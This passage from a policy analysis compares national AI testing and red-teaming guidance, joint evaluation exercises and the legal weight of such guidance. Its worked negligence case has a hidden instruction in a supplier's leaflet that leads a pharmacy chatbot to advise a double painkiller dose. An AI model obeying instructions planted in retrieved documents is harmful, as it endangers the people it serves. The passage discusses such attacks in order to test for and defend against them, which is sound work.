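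On the opposite reading, the smaller remit led to better methods. Most of the detailed technical guidance appeared after the change, including AI 800-2, the statistics in AI 800-3, CAISI's study of cheating and the joint guide to log analysis. These are much more useful to a tester than general advice to evaluate for harm. They also apply outside security, because a confidence interval or a check on an LLM judge is just as valid in a test for discrimination. Security may also be a good subject for developing methods, since software can often verify whether an agent has broken into a practice network.

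This reading overstates the effect of the change of mandate, though. UK AISI had released Inspect in May 2024, and US AISI had published its first work on hijacking agents before Lutnick's announcement, so better methods were probably coming anyway. AI 800-2 and the uplift guidance are also still drafts, and CAISI doesn't always follow its own advice. For instance, its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro leaves out the number of attempts per task.

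On balance, the institutes focused on a narrower set of risks and improved their methods, and there is little sign that one change required the other. A company worried about discrimination can use NIST's statistical methods, but Singapore's kit offers more help with the test itself.

### Which documents their issuers still support

| Document | What has happened since | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
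| *Emerging Processes* (UK, 2023) | No replacement or notice of withdrawal seems to exist | As a list of practices from 2023; its advice on bias no longer matches UK AISI's focus |
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST, 2023) | NIST still lists it but has planned a revision | Give the version and check for a newer one |
| AI 800-1 (second draft, January 2025) | No final version; the order behind it is no longer in force | As an unfinished draft from an earlier administration |
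| AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | Comments closed in March 2026 | As CAISI's advice so far, with the draft's date |
| *Key Practices* (October 2026) | Version 1.0; the agencies expect details to change | As current voluntary guidance |
| SP 2400-102, on attacks (draft, November 2026) | Comments close on 18 December 2026 | For a shared vocabulary of attacks, especially on agents |
| SP 2400-801, on uplift (draft, November 2026) | Comments close on 22 February 2027 | As a proposal that may change |

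On 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft of AI 800-1 came out, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the guidance. NIST kept the draft on its website, so it hasn't disowned the text, but nobody should present it as the American government's current position. The draft's threat profiles are still a sensible way to plan a test, but an evaluator who uses them should justify them on their merits rather than on NIST's authority.

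NIST invites comments on its draft on attacks from people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern these systems (NIST, 2026). A red team that adopts the draft's terms now should note the edition in its report, because a final version could rename or regroup the attacks.

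## How far the guides agree

Official guides can agree in their terms, their recommended steps, or the results people get by following them, but one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee the others. Two evaluators might both offer the pharmacy a "red-team exercise" and mean different things by it, or put the same questions to the same model and report different scores. The four countries have worked on all three kinds of agreement, largely through the Network, but the clearest published comparison of different institutes' results is small and dates from 2024.

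### How the Network developed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) traces the idea to a declaration at the AI summit in Seoul six months earlier. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

Members of the Network met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped the word "safety" from its name. Britain became the coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement from the British science department (DSIT), quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the Network's mission is to build trust. The American account, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), has a different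 emphasis and lists among CAISI's aims for the Network practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments with different aims can still agree on how to calculate a confidence interval, but may find it harder to agree on which risks to test for.

### Shared vocabulary

The best evidence of deliberate alignment is a pair of American and Japanese documents from 2024 called crosswalks, which are tables that set the terms of one framework beside the closest terms in another. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, on terminology, and *Crosswalk 2*, on concepts, compare NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. For example, NIST calls a system reliable if it keeps doing what it is supposed to do, without breaking down, over a set period and in set conditions. A Japanese company with an American customer can look up which principle in Japan's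 guidelines covers reliability.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists a crosswalk with Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, from May 2025, and one with a Korean guidebook.

The American and Japanese crosswalks compare general frameworks for managing risk, not the guides to testing. They connect to Japan's evaluation guide only indirectly, through the Guidelines for Business. *241205AI safety initiative in Japan* (Hiramoto, 2024), a set of slides on the Japanese institute, shows that the guide's ten perspectives came partly from those guidelines. The crosswalks also leave each country with its own terms, and NIST's planned revision of its framework could make them out of date.

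The guides still differ on what "red teaming" means. In Japan's guide, the red team attacks a whole system, including its document store and connected tools. In the American draft on misuse, the red team attacks the safeguards after separate tests have measured the model's capabilities. Britain's 2023 paper puts red teaming under the same heading as evaluation and hardly distinguishes the two. Singapore's kit recommends red teaming in addition to fixed sets of prompts when rare failures matter.

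In Japan's worked exercise, running stored jailbreak prompts was only the first stage. An evaluator who runs 1,000 such prompts against the pharmacy's model might call that alone red teaming, so a contract should describe the attacks and the parts of the system they cover.

### Shared procedure

The Network published eight areas of consensus on 13 February 2026. As UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out, evaluators should:

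- decide what a test is for before they design it;
- explain their methods and choices so that others can repeat the test, with report templates as one way to do this;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, then adjust prompts and settings to match;
- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even on a small budget;
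- report each evaluation separately, including its capability elicitation;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
- consider other languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in them.

These eight areas are broad enough that two evaluators could follow all of them and still run very different tests. None specifies a number of attempts, a sample size or a level of agreement for an LLM judge. NIST calls the consensus "preliminary" and says it reflects much of CAISI's own work, including AI 800-2. The similarity between the consensus and AI 800-2 is therefore weak evidence that ten members reached the same view independently.

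The Network also published five open questions. By July 2026, members had written papers on three of them, according to UK AISI:

| Open question | Member that took it up |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models, which explain how a measured ability could lead to real harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators put first when resources are limited? | France |
| What information should they share or withhold? | Canada |
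| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
| How should they test AI systems, as opposed to models? | Singapore |

The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to start from the decision the test will inform, asking who will make it and which results would change the next step. It recommends beginning with light tests and going deeper only if these find something. For example, if the pharmacy would reject any model that gives dangerous advice about common painkillers, it could use 50 questions on painkillers to rule out a candidate before paying for a full evaluation.

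Members agree that templates are useful, but how much they help depends on how flexible they are. A fixed form makes reports easy to compare, but one designed for benchmarks would have no place to record the route of an attack. A flexible form can fit both benchmarks and red-teaming, but it also lets evaluators leave out awkward details. The guides' reporting advice is uneven without a common form, as the field-by-field comparison showed.

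They also differ on matters other than reporting:

| | United Kingdom | United States | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Dangerous capabilities, system security and societal harms in 2023; mainly security since 2025 | Deliberate misuse in AI 800-1; whatever the evaluator chooses in AI 800-2 | Ten perspectives, plus observation and control of agents | Five risks common to many applications |
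| Object of the test | Mainly frontier models | Mainly models; also agents in AI 800-2 | Whole AI systems | Applications built on LLMs |
| Expected tester | Developer, with outside evaluators before release | Developer; also deployers and third parties in AI 800-2 | The system's managers; a separate team for red teaming | The company with the application, or a tester it hires |
| Thresholds | Developer sets them in advance | Developer applies its own risk tolerance | No pass marks; a points scale for the priority of red-team findings | Company sets pass marks, with zero failures for illegal content and high-stakes topics |

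Most of these differences arise because the guides cover testing different things. The guides are therefore partly complementary, since a frontier developer and the pharmacy need different tests.

Japan and Singapore agree most closely on risks. Each of Singapore's five risks closely matches one of Japan's ten perspectives: hallucination with misinformation, undesirable content with toxic output, bias with fairness, data leakage with privacy, and adversarial prompts with security. They differ more on thresholds. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives one harmful answer about self-harm on a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, it misses Singapore's recommended pass mark. Under Japan's evaluation guide, the pharmacy would have to decide for itself whether one failure is too many.

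Singapore has gone further than the other three in defining a competent tester. On 18 May 2026 it announced a scheme to accredit third-party testing companies, which *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (AI Verify Foundation, 2026) describes as the first of its kind in Asia. A month earlier, it had proposed an international standard for testing generative AI (Tao, *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust*, 2026). If other countries adopt such a standard, they would share a testing procedure more specific than the eight areas.

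### Do two institutes get the same result?

The Network has run three joint testing exercises. The first, in October and November 2024, is the most useful for this question because three institutes ran the same benchmarks on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions:

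| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limits on reply length and to how the software extracted the final answer. For example, a model that solves a problem but runs out of tokens before it states the answer gets no credit.

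After the correction, the Singapore and United States scores almost matched, but Britain's was still 1.6 points below the United States'. If each "±" is one standard error, as in the two institutes' other reports from that time, the difference is about 1.6 ± 1.5 points, so some difference in method may have remained. GSM8K was also an easy test for this model, and scores that are all close to 100% can't differ much.

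The institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0. Britain gave basic instructions and no examples, Singapore added four examples, and the United States asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time tuning detailed instructions. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one. Both scores are valid, since the American one is closer to the model's best performance and the British one shows how it does with a simple prompt. But a reader who saw only the two scores could easily think the institutes had tested different models.

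For the second exercise, in the months before a February 2025 meeting in Paris, members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different computing setups, which was a good opportunity to check whether the results matched. However, the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), does not seem to present their scores alongside Singapore's.

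The exercise showed that translating a test can change what it measures. In one English prompt, the user asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Canada's reviewers of the Cantonese answers found that a prompt about reproducing T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement, because the poem was out of copyright in Canada. French and English reviewers sometimes gave different marks to answers with much the same content.

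LLM judges didn't solve this problem. Japanese reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the LLM judge caught only 41 of them. It caught 11 of the other model's 30 unacceptable answers. The reviewers could see the judge's marks while they worked, which may have inflated the agreement between them.

The separate hacking part of the exercise used common prompts and Inspect from the start. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time compared with the November exercise. But Britain ran the hacking tests for everyone, so they are evidence that a shared protocol is efficient, not that two institutes using it get the same score.

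The third exercise tested agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates its publication to a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The United States was not listed as a participant, although the hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench. In the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

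For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office started from the same baseline settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists these as a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The three then divided up the variations to test. The published results compare models and settings but do not seem to compare the three institutes.

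The results still help show what a shared protocol has to specify. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on success. That seems to conflict with the large differences on SQuAD2.0 in 2024, but the researchers tried only two new prompts, and their intervals were wide.

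In the detailed results, Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F did not, though the list of key findings reverses the two. Model F also had top_p and top_k limits on its choice of words, which may be why higher temperatures did not hurt its results. Two institutes that agree only on temperature could therefore still run different tests.

Institutes that share a protocol also share its mistakes. In one hacking task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues found that this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Institutes that used those instructions could get matching scores that were all too low. They should read some transcripts and check that every task is solvable before they treat matching scores as confirmation.

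## What legal weight the guidance carries

None of these guides obliges anyone to run a test. They are *soft law*, meaning official recommendations that nobody can enforce. A guide can still gain legal force if someone writes it into a contract or statute, turns it into a formal standard, or uses it in court to show what a careful company would have done. By late 2026, contracts and statutes had begun to create duties for some companies, but these were mostly duties to disclose and report, with little about how to test.

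### How the issuers describe their guides

IMDA calls its kit "a set of voluntary guidelines". J-AISI presents its red-teaming guide as "intended to help" developers and providers, and adds that business users may refer to it when they buy an AI system. The British government warned readers not to treat its 2023 paper as mandatory, and NIST describes its guidance as voluntary. The issuers' powers are consistent with these descriptions:

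| Issuer | Legal basis | Can it penalise someone who ignores its guides? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No statute of its own; part of the science department | No |
| NIST, including its AI centre | Federal statutes, one of which told it in 2020 to write a voluntary risk framework | No |
| J-AISI | A government decision of 2024; its secretariat is in a public agency for information technology | No |
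| IMDA | A Singapore statute of 2016 | No, though it can fine telecoms companies under other laws |
| The Network | Cooperation between its members, without a treaty | No |

UK AISI has the weakest legal basis of the four national bodies. No act of Parliament sets out its tasks or gives it a right to test models, so developers can legally refuse access. Ministers were also able to change its focus in 2025 with only an announcement.

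IMDA is the only one of these bodies with real enforcement powers, but those powers cover other fields, and IMDA did not use them to issue the kit. A company that ignores the kit therefore risks no penalty from IMDA.

In 2025, Japan passed a law usually called the AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force that September. Under the act, the government draws up guidelines in line with international norms, studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and advises the companies involved. Businesses that use AI are supposed to cooperate with the government's measures, but the act contains no fines for those that don't. The act also doesn't make J-AISI's guides binding. After an incident, a company might still follow official advice to protect its reputation.

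### A guide filed under "requirements"

Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of digital regulation, gives a different impression. Its entry *Adopted AISI Guide to red teaming methodology on AI safety* classifies the Japanese guide as a "Testing requirement" and the guide's issuer as an "other regulatory body". Its entry on the other Japanese guide, *Adopted AISI guide on evaluation perspectives in Artificial Intelligence safety*, has the same labels.

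Both labels are misleading. A requirement is something a developer must do, but J-AISI describes the red-teaming guide as a summary of basic considerations. The institute isn't a regulator, and some of its staff work for the Information-technology Promotion Agency, the public agency that houses its secretariat. One member of the secretariat, for example, is also a chief researcher at the agency (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The tracker's short description, that the guide aims to assist developers, is accurate. The labels may come from a fixed list with no suitable category for advice.

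The mistake matters because people search such trackers by category. A compliance officer looking for testing requirements in Japan would find two and might budget for a mandatory exercise. A researcher counting requirements by country would overstate how strict Japan is. Anyone unsure about a document can check which law it rests on and what happens to a company that ignores it. The document is advice if ignoring it has no consequences.

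### Government contracts

Government purchasing is the most direct way to make guidance binding, because a company that wants a contract has to accept its terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, took two steps toward this in 2026.

The first was an agreement with CAISI in March. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI would help evaluate models on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out AI, and CAISI and GSA would write guidelines for pre-deployment tests. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* adds that they planned checklists for other agencies to adopt. The agreement itself creates no duties for companies that sell AI, but an agency could later put such a checklist into a contract.

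The second step was a contract clause, which GSA revised twice in about six months. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. In June, GSA narrowed the clause to LLMs that process government data and dropped a ban on foreign components, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final version on 28 September as a *class deviation*, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

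The clause is now in force. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October 2026, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause applies only if the LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it.

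FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the policy lets the government run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses, and suspend use of the LLM at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the answers worse.

The contractor will often need to test the LLM before and after an update to know whether it has to report the update. But the clause does not seem to prescribe AI 800-2 or any other testing method, so the two sides could easily disagree about the result. Suppose a model refused 95% of 200 harmful prompts before an update and 90% of another 200 after it. The drop is 5 ± 5 points, so the contractor could argue that the safeguards may not have weakened. In March, GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it would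 judge such assessments or whether it would publish them.

Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors must pass some duties on to subcontractors that handle government data while doing work described in an appendix to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework therefore helps determine which subcontractors have contractual duties, although its advice on testing remains voluntary.

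The clause also requires the supplier to provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records if a system reasons, retrieves documents or acts in several steps. Mondaq notes that the clause's definition of the LLM's "data outputs" leaves out logs and metadata, so an agency that wants complete evaluation logs should ask for them separately.

### Testing agreements with developers

A testing agreement could also make parts of a guide binding on the company that signs it. For example, a developer could promise to supply a version of its model without safeguards, as the 2023 British paper recommends. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that these agreements allow tests before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024.

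These agreements have given the government access to unreleased models, but their full terms do not seem to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer has promised to follow any guide, or whether either side could go to court if the other broke the agreement. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that CAISI can use an agreement to stop a release.

### Statutes that refer to standards

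California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied to the largest developers since January 2026. Its main duty requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The official digest reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the text of a later California law, summarises this duty.

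A developer could meet this duty by writing that it had considered AI 800-2 and decided not to use it. But SB 53 also requires a developer to implement its own framework, whether or not the framework matches NIST's advice. If the framework says the developer runs every dangerous-capability test five times, the developer must do so. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

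SB 53 also has a more direct link to federal guidance. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The office may let them follow a federal guidance document instead, if the document's reporting standards are at least as strict. The guidance would then be binding on developers that chose this option. The October 2026 practices on agent incidents probably wouldn't qualify, because they make reports to federal agencies voluntary and set no deadline.

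New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, does not bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring reports that the state's attorney general created a unit in November 2026 to enforce this and other AI safety laws.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm. The Act doesn't require companies to test their systems, but it gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through red teaming or other tests. A company also has a defence if it finds the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (a companion to the risk framework) or a similar recognised framework.

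The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile. If NIST removed a subject from the profile, as the White House has asked it to do with the main framework, the conditions for the defence would change without a vote in Texas.

### From a NIST draft to a formal standard

NIST also wants to turn some of its work into international standards, through what it calls *zero drafts*. It began in March 2025 with two subjects, AI testing and the documentation of datasets and models. NIST writes a draft, revises it after public comment and submits it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee proposes the draft and the AI subcommittee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC accepts it, the subcommittee's members negotiate the final text, with NIST as only one contributor among many.

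Even the finished standard would be voluntary. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) explains that "shall" in the draft shows only what a company has to do before it can claim conformity. A developer that ignores the standard breaks no rule. But if it advertises that its model's documentation conforms when a required field is missing, the claim is false, and a customer who relied on it may have a legal complaint.

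A formal standard has more legal weight than a draft once a contract or law refers to the standard. Under a 1995 US law, federal agencies must use such standards where practical, so a finished ISO standard would have a clearer path into government contracts than AI 800-2 does.

The testing standard may leave many details open, though. In its *Outline* (2025), NIST plans a general framework because the field is changing too fast for specific technical rules. A contract could require a supplier to follow such a standard and still not specify how many times a red team should repeat an attack. The documentation draft is more precise because it has templates with required fields, but it covers only datasets and models, not whole systems such as the pharmacy's chatbot. Neither draft has become a standard yet, so neither has bound anyone.

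### Voluntary audits

An audit gives voluntary guidance some weight because the auditor needs something to check the company against. California set up a system for such audits in SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for *independent verification organisations*, auditors that it recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider existing standards and best practices, including those of government bodies, so the criteria could include NIST's advice.

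These auditors may accept payment from the company they assess, but the amount can't depend on the result. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending auditors that takes account of conflicts of interest and poor records. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed a second law at the same time, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 would not require anyone to hire one of these auditors, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls his bill a "voluntary flexible framework". Its main legal effect would be in lawsuits. If an AI system harmed someone, an audit's use of a recognised standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

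An earlier version of the bill may have gone further. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a system of certificates that could have protected developers from liability. Under the final law, a court can still find a company careless even if it passed its audit. The system hasn't bound anyone yet because the criteria don't exist.

Companies can also promise outside audits in voluntary accords with governments or with each other. If the accord isn't a contract, nobody can sue simply because an audit never took place. But a company that tells customers or investors it passed an audit it never had could be breaking ordinary laws against misleading claims.

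### A worked case: the test the pharmacy skipped

No court in the four countries seems to have based a decision on one of these guides yet, but older cases on other kinds of guidance suggest how a court might do so.

Suppose the pharmacy's red team plans to put a false leaflet in the chatbot's document store, to see whether hidden instructions in it can change the advice customers get. Both J-AISI and IMDA recommend looking for such attacks. A manager drops the test so that the chatbot can launch a week earlier, and the red team notes this in its plan. Four months later, someone hides an instruction of this kind in a supplier's leaflet. The chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and she suffers liver damage.

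The institute or agency that published a guide could not fine the pharmacy for dropping the test in any of the four countries. The customer could sue for negligence, but she would have to show that the pharmacy owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that this caused her injury. A guide would mainly help her prove the second point, as evidence that a careful company would have known about the danger and tested for it.

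Causation may be harder to prove. If the attack works 5% of the time, ten independent attempts would have given the red team only a 40% chance of seeing it succeed. Claimants in Britain, Singapore and the United States generally have to show that their version is more likely than not to be true, and it would take 14 attempts to raise the chance above 50%. Japanese courts look for a high degree of probability, so 14 would probably be too few there. The customer would also have to show that the pharmacy would have fixed the weakness. Judges don't decide such questions by formula, but the pharmacy's lawyers would point it out if the red team had planned only a few attempts.

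**In Britain**, courts already use voluntary standards as evidence. In *Ward v The Ritz Hotel* (1992), a man had fallen over a low balcony railing. The Court of Appeal treated a British Standard on railing height as strong evidence of what was reasonable, although the standard did not bind the hotel. The British AI guides are for frontier developers, so lawyers for the pharmacy's customer would have to rely on the Japanese or Singaporean guide, which would probably carry less weight in an English court. The pharmacy regulator could also investigate, but under its own rules.

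**In the United States**, the case would usually fall under state law, and a jury might decide it. Judges often admit voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care. The pharmacy couldn't rely on the defense that few competitors run such tests. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs had none. NIST's generative AI profile, which recommends red teaming against hidden instructions, is probably the closest American guide.

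The customer would also have a good chance of getting the red team's plan, because American courts give each side broad access to the other's documents before trial. The Texas defence wouldn't help the pharmacy, since it applies to actions by the state's attorney general under the AI act, not to a negligence claim.

**In Japan**, the guide fits the facts best because J-AISI's worked exercise covers a chatbot with a document store. A 1996 Supreme Court decision in a medical case is also a useful precedent. A doctor had checked a patient's blood pressure every five minutes after giving an anaesthetic, although the drug's package insert specified every two. Five minutes was common practice, but the court held that departing from the insert implied negligence unless the doctor had a good reason.

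A Japanese court might treat J-AISI's guide similarly, but the package insert gave a precise instruction about a known danger, while the guide offers general considerations. The customer might also have trouble getting the plan, because Japanese law exempts from disclosure some documents that a company writes only for internal use. Under the AI Promotion Act, the government could study the incident and advise the pharmacy, but this would not compensate her.

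Singapore's negligence law grew out of English law, and IMDA's kit has a section on this kind of attack. But IMDA lets each company decide how much testing its application needs, and the pharmacy could argue that it had made such a decision. That argument would be much stronger if its records contained a risk assessment instead of a note about the launch date.

Running the test would not have guaranteed the pharmacy a defence in any of these countries. If the red team had found the weakness and the pharmacy had launched anyway, the report would show that the pharmacy knew about the danger.

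### Should the guidance be binding?

Voluntary guidance can be quick to update, as its supporters often point out. J-AISI, for example, could add questions about agents to its evaluation guide without waiting for a new law. But in the United States, AI 800-1 has been a draft since 2024, while GSA's binding clause went from a first draft to taking effect in under eight months. GSA could move quickly partly because its clause covers only companies that want its contracts, and a statute for everyone would probably take longer.

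The need for candour is a better argument for keeping the guides voluntary. A red team that writes "we found this and had no time to fix it" creates evidence against its own company. If the law also required it to send every finding to a regulator, the company might choose testers who test less thoroughly. Keeping the guidance voluntary doesn't remove the problem, because voluntary records can also end up in court, as the pharmacy's plan shows. A law can address part of the problem by limiting who sees sensitive information. Under SB 813, auditors may remove trade secrets and security details from their annual reports, but they must keep the full information for five years.

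The science of testing is also immature. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis app needs greater accuracy than one for general customer enquiries. A fixed rule could also make a mistake permanent. If IMDA's low estimate of 10,000 prompts for very rare failures were the legal minimum, many companies would probably stop there, whereas today a tester can use more. This is a good reason not to put sample sizes into law, but it doesn't apply to basic records such as the model's version, the number of attempts and the logs, which are useful whichever testing method turns out to be best.

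Supporters of binding rules point out that companies follow voluntary guidance unevenly, as the 2023 review of six frontier developers' policies suggested. A company that tests thoroughly has to pay for staff and accept delays, which gives an advantage to competitors that skip the work. A legal duty would reduce that advantage. Critics reply that companies may do only the minimum the law requires, such as having a red team run old prompts for an afternoon. Lawmakers can make this harder by requiring records that an outsider can check, though someone then has to pay for the checking.

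The other main argument for binding rules is that a guide itself gives an injured person no remedy. Opponents can answer that negligence law already provides one, and the pharmacy's customer does have a claim. But to win, she must get the evidence and prove that the missing test would have made a difference. A job applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn that anyone skipped a test. A duty to keep test records and disclose them after harm would probably help such people more than a duty to follow one particular guide.
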